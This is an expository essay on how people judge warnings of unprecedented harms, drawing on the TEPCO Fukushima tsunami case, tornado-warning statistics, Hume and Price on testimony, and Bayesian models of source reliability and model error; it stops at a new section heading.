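# How people judge the credibility of warnings about unprecedented extreme harms from emerging technologies

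## What judging a warning of an unprecedented harm involves

A warning is a statement by an identifiable source that a harm may happen unless someone acts. Most warnings concern harms that have happened before. A doctor who warns a smoker about lung cancer, for example, can point to millions of earlier smokers. People who warn about a new technology often have no such record to point to. The harm they describe is unprecedented, which means that nothing of its kind or scale has happened before, so no one can calculate how often it occurs. People who hear the warning have to judge it by other means, and they can err by dismissing a true warning or accepting a false one.

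Sakae Muto had to make such a judgment in the summer of 2008. He was second in command of the nuclear division at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and his engineers told him that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. A TEPCO subsidiary had calculated the height from a 2002 assessment by the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body. Seismologists at the Headquarters thought that a magnitude-8 tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment, and to leave the tsunami height the plant was designed for unchanged until the study was finished. In March 2011 a tsunami destroyed the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted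 down.

The danger came from the sea rather than an invention, so the case is an imperfect model for warnings about technology, but it is recorded in detail. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) reconstructs the episode from court records in which people who heard the number explain how they interpreted it. They were speaking after the disaster, and some had reason to present themselves well.

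### Four questions in one decision

Muto had to judge whether the claim was plausible, whether its source was reliable, how bad the harm would be, and whether the benefits of acting outweighed the drawbacks. Someone who hears a warning can find it convincing on one of these points and unconvincing on another.

Plausibility is how probable the hearer thought the claim was before anyone asserted it. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a manager under Muto, told prosecutors that he felt "a strong sense of discomfort with the 15.7 meter figure". After the accident, a TEPCO spokesman defended the company by calling the 2008 calculation hypothetical, since no such tsunami had happened off Fukushima before, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. Both men were judging how plausible the wave was, and could have said the same thing whoever had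 brought them the number.

A source is reliable to the extent that its competence and honesty make its statements depend on the truth. The Mainichi's *TEPCO staffer testifies execs put off tsunami measures at Fukushima plant* (2018) reports the testimony of an engineer who wanted the company to use the assessment because prominent seismologists supported it. Masao Yoshida, who ran the department, told investigators, "Academics can say it's possible as much as they like." He did not think that was enough to base a plant's design on.

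Judges who had years to consider the same assessment also disagreed. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court, hearing a shareholders' suit, found that it had "a considerable scientific reliability" (The Asahi, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). The Supreme Court took the opposite view when it made Muto's criminal acquittal final (Newsday, 2025). In June 2025 (*The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, 2026), the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' victory, and its presiding judge held that the assessment was not a sufficient basis for action (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*). The higher standard of proof in criminal cases may explain part of the split, but it cannot explain the reversal within the civil case. The rulings also do not settle how good the seismology was, because the judges were deciding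 who should be liable.

A warning's credibility, or how believable it is to its hearer, consists of its plausibility and the reliability of its source, which probability theory has a formal rule for combining. The severity of the harm is a separate matter. The District Court judges thought that a nuclear accident "could lead to the collapse of our nation", and concluded that an operator must guard against one even if the chance is remote. That conclusion doesn't depend on any particular view about whether the tsunami would come. In practice, hearers let the severity of a harm affect how credible they find the warning, sometimes with good reason, since very large events are usually rarer than moderate ones. Yamashita seems to have balked at the size of the number more than at how it was derived, since he admitted to prosecutors that he and his colleagues had no particular scientific grounds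 for rejecting the engineers' judgment.

Whether to act depends on all of this and on the price. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of that loss that a precaution would prevent, and *C* the precaution's cost. On a simple expected-cost calculation the precaution pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

If a precaution would entirely prevent a loss 1,000 times its cost, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 1 in 1,000, so a manager could think the seismologists almost certainly wrong and still build. The answer also depends on which precaution is being considered. Yamashita thought it unrealistic to prepare for such a water level, and his engineers had been looking at an offshore breakwater and a seawall. The District Court thought TEPCO could instead have made the main buildings and equipment watertight in about two years.

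When *L* is enormous, the formula justifies very large costs even at very small probabilities. But for an unprecedented harm, nobody can reliably tell a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10 million. The decision therefore still depends on judgments of plausibility and source reliability, which people disagreed about in the first place.

### From hearing to acting

Muto's July decision looks like disbelief, but he may have believed the warning or been undecided. In June, according to trial testimony in the newspaper report *TEPCO worker*, he had told the engineers to look into permits for a seawall. Toshiaki Sakai, who managed the tsunami engineers, took the July decision as "buying time", which Muto could have wanted to do whether or not he believed the warning.

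Sorensen's *Public Confidence in Local Management Officials*, a 1984 conference paper, lists six steps from an emergency warning to the response: people hear the warning, understand it, believe it, personalize it (see it as relevant to themselves), decide what to do, and respond. A warning can fail at any step, and the warning at TEPCO had trouble at nearly all of them.

The tsunami engineers struggled to get a hearing. They appear to have had two chances to discuss the risk with Muto, and Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could meet their superiors in the smoking room. Both sides had gaps in their understanding. Yoshida described himself as "almost an amateur" on tsunami design, and the tsunami engineers did not know in any detail what flooding would do to a reactor. Yamashita is the clearest example of someone not believing the warning. The fourth step is accepting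 that the warning applies to oneself, and it usually fails when a resident believes the river will flood but thinks his own house is safe. TEPCO's later defence was partly similar, since it accepted that large tsunamis had occurred elsewhere along the trench but said none had occurred off this stretch of coast. The next step was deciding how to respond, and Muto decided to wait.

The last step is the most instructive because the people who failed to act believed the warning. Toshimichi Kaneto, one of the engineers, testified that he was fairly sure the outside study would still point to a tsunami "of a certain scale" and that the company would eventually build defences. In 2009 his group proposed a joint team to plan them. The manager responsible for making components earthquake-resistant asked Sakai whether he could really go to busy manufacturers with an undetermined water level. The level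 was undetermined because Muto had sent it out for study the year before, and Sakai conceded the point.

So whether people act on a warning does not prove whether they believe it. The engineers, for example, wanted defences partly because the regulator had ordered a safety review and they expected the plant to fail it.

Sorensen was writing about a dispute over the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, where opponents argued that the public would ignore or defy emergency instructions from a utility it distrusted. In one poll, 62% of respondents said they would not trust the utility at all for emergency information. Sorensen read the research as showing that people who distrust a source mostly carry on as usual or look for more information, and seldom do the opposite of what they hear. He added, without giving a figure, that credibility explains only a small percentage of poor responses.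 He was arguing one side of a licensing fight, but later work also treats credibility as one influence among several. Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*. The summary of that review in Focus on Floods' *Communication of emergency public warnings* (2013) lists credibility, consistency and accuracy, as well as the hearer's age, gender and previous experience. Mileti and Peek (2000) write that people take protective action when they see themselves as in imminent danger and the action as appropriate.

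Sorensen reports that when people do not expect a disaster, the credibility of the source has no influence on whether they believe the warning. This finding matters more for unprecedented harms than for floods. If it holds generally, being trusted may help a messenger very little when the audience finds the claim outlandish. Sorensen cites only one article, from 1977, to support the finding, so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

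The six steps are based on warnings about hurricanes, floods and eruptions, where an official can name a place and tell people to leave it today. Someone warning about a technology may be unable to name a place or a date, and may have nothing to ask of an ordinary listener. This makes the personalizing and deciding steps difficult even for a person who is convinced. Researchers call an issue's rank among a person's concerns its salience, which is separate from belief, so someone can sincerely believe in a danger and still be more concerned about everyday matters such as paying the rent.

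### What "unprecedented" can mean

People use the word for three different situations, and the hearer has different evidence to work with in each.

Sometimes the harm has never happened at any size. In 1944 nobody had set off a nuclear bomb, so a person who heard that one could destroy a city had no past cases to judge from. The evidence had to come from the mechanism. Physicists knew that uranium nuclei split and release neutrons, and they could calculate what a large enough mass would do.

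In other cases, the harm has happened, but never at the scale described. Dam failures have killed tens of thousands of people, as in the Chinese province of Henan in 1975, but none has killed a million. People judging such a warning can extrapolate from smaller disasters, and the argument is about whether the largest ones follow the same pattern.

The third kind of harm is one that nobody could have observed, because nobody would have survived it. Physicists on the wartime bomb project asked whether a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere, and their calculations indicated that it would not. Governments have since carried out about two thousand nuclear tests without igniting the air. But anyone able to count those tests must be living in a world where none of them did, so how much the record should reassure people is disputed. For the first two kinds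 of harm, a long period without the harm is ordinary evidence of safety, though it may be weak.

Whether a harm counts as unprecedented also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases people compare it with. TEPCO's spokesman compared the 2008 estimate with the history of the sea off Fukushima and found no precedent. The seismologists at the Headquarters treated the whole Japan Trench as one zone, which had produced the Meiji-Sanriku tsunami of 1896 that the subsidiary used for its calculation. Much of the dispute inside TEPCO was about which past cases to compare the estimate with, though the participants seldom described it that way.

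### False alarms and misses

A hearer can accept or dismiss a warning, and the danger can be real or not. That gives four outcomes.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning given and heeded** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning, or warning dismissed** | Miss | Correct dismissal |

Weather forecasters have used a table like this since the nineteenth century. Kennedy, Brooks and Correia trace its use for tornadoes to Sergeant J. P. Finley in *NWS Tornado Warnings*. Forecasters calculate two measures from it. The probability of detection is the share of real dangers that got a warning, and the false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by a real danger.

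With evidence of a fixed quality, a forecaster can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and can reduce false alarms only by accepting more misses. Suppose 20 of 100 storms will produce a tornado (the numbers are invented), and she gives each storm a score from radar images that is informative but imperfect. If she warns at any score above 5, she misses 4 tornadoes and raises 24 false alarms. If complaints lead her to raise the threshold to 7, false alarms fall to 6, but she misses 10 tornadoes. Her skill hasn't changed, and to reduce both kinds of error she needs better radar or a better understanding of storms.

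Something close to this seems to have happened in the United States. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that the share of tornadoes warned of in advance rose from about a quarter in 1986 to about two thirds in the early 2000s, while the false alarm ratio slowly fell. Both measures improved, so the warnings must have been getting better. In 2012 the Weather Service shortened its standard warning and apparently began to put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The false alarm ratio fell again, but so did the share of tornadoes warned of in advance, from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016. A different mix of storms explains less than a tenth of that drop. Brooks and Correia inferred the change of emphasis from the pattern of warnings, and the shorter warnings make the two periods harder to compare. But their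 inference is consistent with the finding by Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, that the service met its official false alarm goal in 9 of 12 years and consistently missed its detection goal.

The Weather Service aims for no more than 71% of its tornado warnings to be false alarms. That goal is defensible if an unnecessary hour in the basement does far less harm than a tornado that strikes without warning, and the expected-cost rule above supports the same conclusion. Someone who acts on every warning with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true will respond to an average of 999 false alarms for each real danger, and may be right to do so. A false alarm therefore doesn't show that the people who heeded it judged badly. Similarly, a single miss, including Muto's, shows little about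 the hearer's general policy.

Tornado forecasters also have an advantage over people who warn about technologies, because they can fill in the table. People's response to a warning doesn't affect whether a tornado comes, and the United States has over a thousand tornadoes a year. If a government restricts a technology because of a warning and no disaster follows, outside observers cannot tell whether the restriction prevented a disaster (a hit) or there was never any danger (a false alarm).

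### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the problem with several methods, each with its own limits. Probability theory can show how much a warning should change a hearer's beliefs given certain starting assumptions, but it can't supply those assumptions. Experimenters can identify causes by changing one feature of a message at a time, but their subjects usually face imaginary dangers and have nothing at stake. Field researchers study people in real danger, mostly from hazards that recur every year. Historians can study officials who received reports of something unprecedented, but they choose cases whose outcomes they already know. The record of past warnings about technology could give a rough success rate if someone counted the forgotten false warnings as well as the famous true ones. Surveys on AI measure what people say they believe, and sometimes how they rank it, but not what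 they would do. Forecasting records show whose probabilities have been accurate, but only on questions that resolve within a few years.

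## Probability theory: how far testimony should move belief in something that has never happened

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume published "Of Miracles", an essay on whether testimony can ever make it reasonable to believe in something contrary to all experience. He was writing about religion, but his argument applies to any report of an unprecedented event. TEPCO's spokesman relied on a version of it when he called the 2008 tsunami calculation hypothetical because no such wave had struck Fukushima before. In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Earman reprints the essay with several early replies and uses modern probability theory to criticize it at length.

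Hume argued that people believe witnesses because they have found by experience that reports usually match the facts. But people also learn the laws of nature from experience, and that experience is uniform. When someone hears that a dead man has come back to life, his experience of witnesses conflicts with his experience of nature, and Hume thought he should side with the stronger. He concluded that no testimony could establish a miracle unless the testimony's falsehood "would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish".

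People in hot countries could never have learned about ice this way. Hume dealt with this difficulty by adding the example of an Indian prince who had never known cold weather and refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume wrote that the prince "reasoned justly" in demanding very strong testimony, because frost resembled nothing he had seen. In a later note, Hume added that the people of Sumatra have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they cannot be sure what would happen to it there.

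The note weakens his argument, because all the prince's experience came from warm weather and was poor evidence about the cold. Warnings about a new technology usually concern conditions that nobody has tried, so the hearer is in much the same position. Hume was also more open to reports of disaster than his reputation suggests. He thought philosophers ought to accept that darkness had covered the earth for eight days in January 1600 if writers in every language agreed that it had. Because so much in nature decays, he argued, "very extensive and uniform" testimony could establish a catastrophe, but he would not accept such testimony that Queen Elizabeth had risen from the dead.

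### Price's lottery

Richard Price, a dissenting minister who had arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, answered Hume in 1767. He argued that an unheard-of event differs from past experience but does not contradict it. If he saw a man calm a storm with a word, for example, his memories of earlier storms would still be accurate.

Price also pointed out that people believe reports of very improbable events every day. Before a lottery is drawn, the odds against any particular ticket may be millions to one, yet readers believe a newspaper's one-line report that it has won. Newspapers make mistakes far more often than once in millions of reports, so a reader who followed Hume's maxim as Price understood it would have to reject the result of every lottery. Hume wrote to Price that his case was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", but nobody knows whether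 Hume ever decided if it was right.

Earman also objects to what Hume took uniform experience to prove. If a law that has never failed gets a probability of 1, an exception to it gets a probability of 0, and no later evidence can raise that. Physicists have observed vast numbers of protons without seeing one decay, but they still spend money on experiments to look for decay, which would be pointless if they reasoned as Hume did. The prince, too, should have given water freezing a probability above zero. He had presumably seen vapour condense and molten metal harden as they cooled, so he had some reason to think that water might do something similar. Others defend Hume, including Fogelin (2003) in his book *A Defense of Hume on Miracles*.

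### When extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan made popular the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the idea is much older. Peter Annet, who attacked the story of the resurrection in the 1740s, wrote that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof". In Bayesian terms, where belief comes in degrees that obey the rules of probability, the saying is close to a piece of arithmetic:

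odds after the report = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a hearer gives a claim a probability of 1 in 1,000, the odds are 1 to 999. After hearing a report of it, he should think the claim more likely than not only if the report is more than 999 times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false. Earman finds it "risible" to credit Hume or Annet with deep insight here, since everyone in the eighteenth-century debate already agreed that miracles needed very strong evidence.

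The saying misleads when people take it to mean that the evidence must look impressive. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a witness who reports the winning number correctly nine times in ten says that ticket 79 has won. When she is wrong, she is equally likely to name any losing ticket. If 79 did not win, the chance that she would name it is about 1 in 10 million, so the likelihood ratio is about 9 million and the listener should be 90% confident that 79 won. As Price said, the number of tickets does not affect this result.

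Price was wrong to think this held for honest witnesses generally. Suppose an urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who gets the colour right nine times in ten reports the colour of a ball drawn at random. If she says it is white, the probability that it is white is only 1 in 112. Her report is just nine times as likely if the ball is white as if it is black, because a witness who misperceives a black ball can only say "white", whereas one who misreads a lottery number could give many different wrong numbers. Laplace worked through both cases in 1814.

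So the hearer needs to ask how easily the report could have come about if the claim were false. Price noted, in discussing deliberate deceit, that people would readily believe that ticket 1500 was drawn first in a lottery but would hesitate to believe the same of ticket 1. The two draws are equally improbable, but he reasoned that someone inventing a story to cause surprise is more likely to choose number 1.

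Annet added that the more momentous a matter is, the more certain its evidence should be. This separate demand is doubtful for warnings, because a harm can be momentous without being improbable, and its severity is usually a reason to act on weaker evidence.

### A source that may be unreliable

Examples with lotteries and urns assume that the source's error rate is known, but someone who hears a warning often doubts both the source and the claim, and each doubt affects the other. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes the model and tests it on people.

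In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source makes the claim with a fixed probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true. The prior probability of the claim is *h*, and the probability that the source is reliable is *r*. There are four possible situations. The last two columns count the reports in 10,000 cases when *h* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.8.

| Situation | Probability | Chance of the report | Reports if *a* = 0.5 | Reports if *a* = 0.05 |
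|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, source reliable | *hr* | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Claim true, source unreliable | *h*(1 − *r*) | *a* | 10 | 1 |
| Claim false, source reliable | (1 − *h*)*r* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim false, source unreliable | (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*) | *a* | 990 | 99 |

Multiplying the second column by the third and adding up the rows gives the total probability of hearing the report, *hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*. The claim is true in the first two rows, and the source is reliable in the first and third. Therefore

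P(claim | report) = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

P(reliable | report) = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

With *a* = 0.5, the hearer's belief in the claim rises from 0.01 to about 0.08 (90 of 1,080 reports), and his belief that the source is reliable falls from 0.8 to about 0.07. With *a* = 0.05, the same starting beliefs lead to 0.45 for the claim and 0.44 for the source's reliability. The two cases differ only in *a*, the probability that an unreliable source would make this claim.

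In this model, a source loses credibility whenever the probability of the claim (*h*) is lower than the probability that an unreliable source would make it (*a*). Someone who sincerely warns of an unprecedented harm should expect this loss, even with a perfectly rational audience. She can reduce it by making a claim with a low *a*. Vague prophecies of doom have a high *a* because unreliable people often make them, and Hume observed that people enjoy passing on marvels. Detailed claims have a lower *a*, as do claims that the speaker must sacrifice something to make.

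The same formula applies to the lottery. If an unreliable witness picks a ticket at random, *a* equals *h*, and P(claim | report) is almost exactly *r*, however many tickets there are. In the urn example, *a* stays constant as *h* shrinks.

Honest experts can be wrong in their predictions about new technology, so it is unrealistic to assume that a reliable source never errs. If reliable sources get this kind of question wrong 5% of the time and *a* = 0.05, belief in the claim rises only to about 0.13 instead of 0.45, because honest mistakes now account for most of the reports. The hearer's trust in the source rises slightly, to 0.83. He can therefore consistently believe that a scientist is honest and able and that her warning is probably mistaken.

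### More than one witness

When *a* = 0.05, the likelihood ratio in the original model is 81. A second, independent witness with the same characteristics multiplies the odds by 81 again, raising belief from 0.45 to about 0.985. When *a* = 0.5, the ratio is only 9, so belief reaches 0.45 after two witnesses and 0.88 after three.

Earman, following a calculation by Charles Babbage in 1838, shows that enough independent witnesses who agree can make any claim with a prior probability above zero as probable as one likes, provided each is even slightly more likely to report the event when it happens than when it doesn't. For example, if each witness would report an event 60% of the time if it happened and 50% of the time if it did not, 76 agreeing witnesses are enough to make a one-in-a-million claim more likely than not. For any fallible witness, some claims are too improbable to believe on her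 word, but a sceptic can't conclude from improbability alone that no possible witness could establish them.

The hardest condition to meet is that the witnesses be independent. Earman considers the many Americans who say that aliens abducted them and who draw similar pictures of their captors. He thinks the similarity shows the influence of television, since people who have watched the same programmes would draw similar aliens whether or not they had been abducted. If a second witness is repeating the first, her report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it adds no evidence.

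Partial dependence between witnesses also greatly reduces how much a second report should raise belief. In the example where *a* = 0.05, suppose there is an even chance that the second witness is copying the first. Her report then raises belief from 0.45 to 0.59, instead of the 0.985 it would reach if she were independent. Even a 1 in 10 chance of copying limits it to 0.86. At TEPCO, everyone who repeated the figure of 15.7 metres was relying on the same 2002 assessment, so a manager had no reason to grow more confident with each engineer who mentioned it. Agreement between separate calculations from separate data would have justified more confidence.

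### Sources that count as evidence for the opposite

In the Bovens and Hartmann model, a source is at worst useless. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere proposed a model in which a source's claim can also be evidence that the claim is false. Collins and colleagues call such a source anti-reliable, and give the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another, leading the customer to conclude that it must be the worse of the two.

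The hearer in this model assigns a probability to every possible degree of accuracy, from always right to always wrong, rather than sorting sources into two types. He revises all these probabilities after each message. A simplified case with only two levels of accuracy shows what can happen. Suppose he thinks a speaker is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 20% of the time, and she makes a claim that he considers 1% probable. His belief in the claim rises only to 1.2%, but he now thinks there is an 88% chance that she is the inaccurate kind, and expects her to be right only 28% of the time. Her next statement therefore counts as evidence against whatever it claims. If he had considered that claim a toss-up, his belief in it falls from 50% to 28%.

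The two models therefore have different implications for someone who delivers an outlandish warning before a more ordinary one. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the outlandish warning can leave the audience unmoved by the ordinary one, while in Olsson and Angere's it can lead them to believe the opposite of the ordinary one. In computer simulations, groups of artificial agents that follow Olsson and Angere's model typically split into opposing camps, each treating the other's messages as evidence that the opposite is true.

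To be anti-reliable, however, a source must have some connection to the truth. The car dealer has one because he knows which car is bad and wants to sell it. A crank who predicts disaster every year knows nothing about whether this year is different, so his prediction is no evidence either way, and hearers who become more confident of safety because of it are making a mistake.

### What a clean record proves

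Hearers can also consider the past record, which is clean for an unprecedented harm. Laplace's rule of succession is the classic formula for turning a clean record into a probability. If something has gone well *n* times out of *n*, the probability that it will go well next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this rule, a dam that has stood for 98 years has a 99 in 100 chance of standing for another year, and a 1 in 100 chance of failing. Under the same assumptions, it has an even chance of failing at some point in the next 99 years. Price had made a related point against Hume, writing that however often an event has happened, the record does not make it even probable that it will always happen.

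The rule assumes that the chance is the same on every trial and that, before the first trial, the hearer regards every possible value of that chance as equally likely. The second assumption matters little when there is a long record, but it greatly affects the estimate for a new technology. For a machine that has never run, *n* is 0, and the rule gives an even chance of disaster in the first year if the hearer counts in years. If the hearer counts in days, the chance of disaster in that year is 365/366, or 99.7%. The two figures differ only because of the unit of time, so neither is very reliable.

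The first assumption fails when conditions are new. After 10,000 days without ice, the prince could use the rule to put the chance of ice the next day at 1 in 10,002. That may be a fair estimate for another warm day, but it doesn't apply to a January in Muscovy. Similarly, how far safe experience with a small reactor or a weak virus applies to a large reactor or a strong virus depends on whether the mechanism of harm changes with scale. The new conditions may also be safer. The hearer has to look at the mechanism to find out, because the rule can't show whether the risk is higher or lower.

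People disagree about whether even a long safe record under constant conditions should reassure anyone about harms that would leave no survivors. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010 that people who estimate such risks from the historical record will underestimate them. Suppose some kind of catastrophe strikes half of all inhabited planets and wipes out everyone on nine tenths of those it strikes. Of every 100 planets, 50 escape and 5 are struck but survive. Only 5 of the 55 surviving planets, or 9%, were struck, although the true rate is 50%. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow".

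In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) denies that the shadow biases risk estimates, and the EA Forum's *anthropic shadow* page also lists a 2022 post arguing against the idea. One way to put the objection is that survival is itself evidence about the risk. Compare the planets above with others where the catastrophe strikes only 5% of the time. The chance that a planet survives with a clean record is 50% in the first case and 95% in the second. An indestructible observer watching from outside would use the same numbers. A clean record therefore favours the lower risk as strongly for the survivors as for that observer, so there is no bias to correct.

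The main question is whether people may treat their own survival as something that might not have happened. A prisoner who survives being shot at by fifty marksmen should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. This example makes the objection persuasive. If the objection is right, a long history of survival does count against a large constant risk, but it still proves little about a danger that has only just arisen.

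### The chance that the model is wrong

Officials often answer a warning of unprecedented harm with a calculation that the probability is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that hearers should seldom accept such a number as it stands, because it holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument. Then

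P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the report's figure.

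A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. They also give the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers, who were experts in a mature science and knew what was at stake, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

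Particle colliders are the paper's main case. Before a collider began operating in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would turn the whole Earth into more of itself, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, far above the risk the argument was meant to bound. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the reasoning had a gap, because observers would find their planet intact however dangerous such collisions were. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, this was less of a flaw than it seemed. Some physicists have given much lower estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who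 co-wrote a safety analysis of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, though it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of an argument.

Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of error should mostly raise an estimate of one in a billion rather than lower it, because there is almost no room below it. They also apply this argument to their own paper, saying that even a reader who thinks the paper is 90% likely to be mistaken should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

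A more serious weakness is the figure for P(*X* | not *A*), which they admit is very hard to estimate. If the hearer thinks that a flawed argument would still leave only a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the total probability is 2 in a billion, so the estimate doubles instead of rising a thousandfold. A hearer who can think of no way for the harm to occur has reason to choose the lower figure. The possibility of model error is therefore a reason to examine the proposed mechanism closely, but a poor reason to fear every harm with a small estimated probability.

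Safety analysts can also improve P(*A*) by giving several independent arguments. In the analysis he co-wrote, Mangano argued that any black holes from the later collider would evaporate. If they did not, they could not lose their electric charge either, and natural collisions would then have produced similar black holes that destroyed stars astronomers can still see. The danger could be real only if all three arguments failed.

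The same reasoning applies to anyone who is nearly certain of disaster. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes a catastrophe 99.9% probable. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the argument is flawed, and the catastrophe is only 10% probable in that case, the overall probability is about 91%.

### When to act on a warning one doesn't believe

A hearer can think a warning is probably false and still have good reason to act on it. Rearranging the expected-cost rule gives the threshold that *p*, his probability for the harm after hearing the warning, has to pass before a precaution pays for itself. If the precaution costs *C* and would prevent a share *s* of the loss *L*, he should take it when

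*p* > *C* / (*sL*)

Suppose a loss would be $1 billion, and a precaution costing $10 million would prevent half of it. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 10/500, or 2%. A hearer who starts at 1% should do nothing. Then he hears the warning from the earlier example with *a* = 0.5, the unfavourable case, and his belief rises to 1 in 12. He should now take the precaution, even though he thinks the claim is probably false and the source probably unreliable. Across twelve similar cases, he would spend $120 million on precautions. On average, eleven of them would be unnecessary and the other would prevent $500 million in losses.

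He might do better to ask for a second opinion. If an equally good independent source confirms the danger, his belief rises to 45%. If that source denies it, his belief falls back to 1% and he can save his money. Waiting for the answer is worth about $4 million to him, so he should wait if the cost of the study plus the expected loss from harm in the meantime is less than that. Muto's decision to send the tsunami assessment out for study was a request for a second opinion, and it can be defended or attacked on these terms without asking whether he believed the warning.

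The threshold becomes very low when the possible loss is enormous. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from running a collider, the probability that it destroys the Earth must be below about 1.5 in 10 million, counting only the 6.5 billion people then alive. Including future generations lowers the threshold much further. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common calculations overstate the loss of future generations, partly because they ignore background risk. If other dangers have a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity in any given century, preventing this one adds about a hundred centuries on average, rather than millions.

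As *L* grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero. This leads to an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. An unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if he refuses. The man thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but if he decides by multiplying probabilities by losses, the stranger can keep naming bigger numbers until the man hands over the wallet. Anyone can exploit this rule by exaggerating, so it looks like a bad rule for dealing with warnings.

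One reply is that the expected losses cancel. Ord and colleagues make this argument about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it will not destroy the world, but since there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The reply works less well against the mugger, because his threat is at least slight evidence about which choice is dangerous.

The mugger's threat also probably becomes less likely to be true as the number of deaths he names grows. An unreliable source can name a large number as easily as a small one, so he is as likely to threaten a trillion deaths as a billion, and the larger threat does not raise the likelihood ratio. The prior probability that he can kill a trillion people is lower than the prior probability that he can kill a billion. If the prior falls at least as fast as the number rises, he gains nothing by exaggerating. Critics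 answer that probability theory does not guarantee that priors fall that quickly.

Others would ignore probabilities below some cutoff, or set a ceiling on how bad any outcome can be rated. Either rule justifies refusing the mugger, but a cutoff allows small risks to add up. If regulators ignore every risk below one in a million, they will approve a thousand separate projects that each have half that chance of causing a catastrophe, and accept a total risk of about 1 in 2,000. A ceiling makes additional deaths count for less and less once the toll is high enough, which many people find hard to accept.

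All of these replies concern probabilities too small for anyone to estimate. A hearer who puts a danger at 1 in 12, or even 1 in 1,000, is judging the kind of risk that insurance and fire regulations ordinarily deal with. He still has to compare that probability with the threshold, and can't dismiss the warning as a Pascal's mugging just because the harm is vast.

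## Experiments on imagining extreme events

People who hear a warning need a starting probability before they can apply any of these rules. Psychologists have found that people often base it on how easily they can picture the event.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this habit in 1973 and named it the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, students listened to a list of 39 names, for example those of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Asked which group was larger, 80 of 99 students wrongly chose the famous one. Famous names came to mind more easily, and the students took this as a sign that there were more of them. The habit usually works, because common things are easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge the likelihood of unique events in much the same way, by noticing how hard it is to construct a story that leads to the event.

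### Picturing an event

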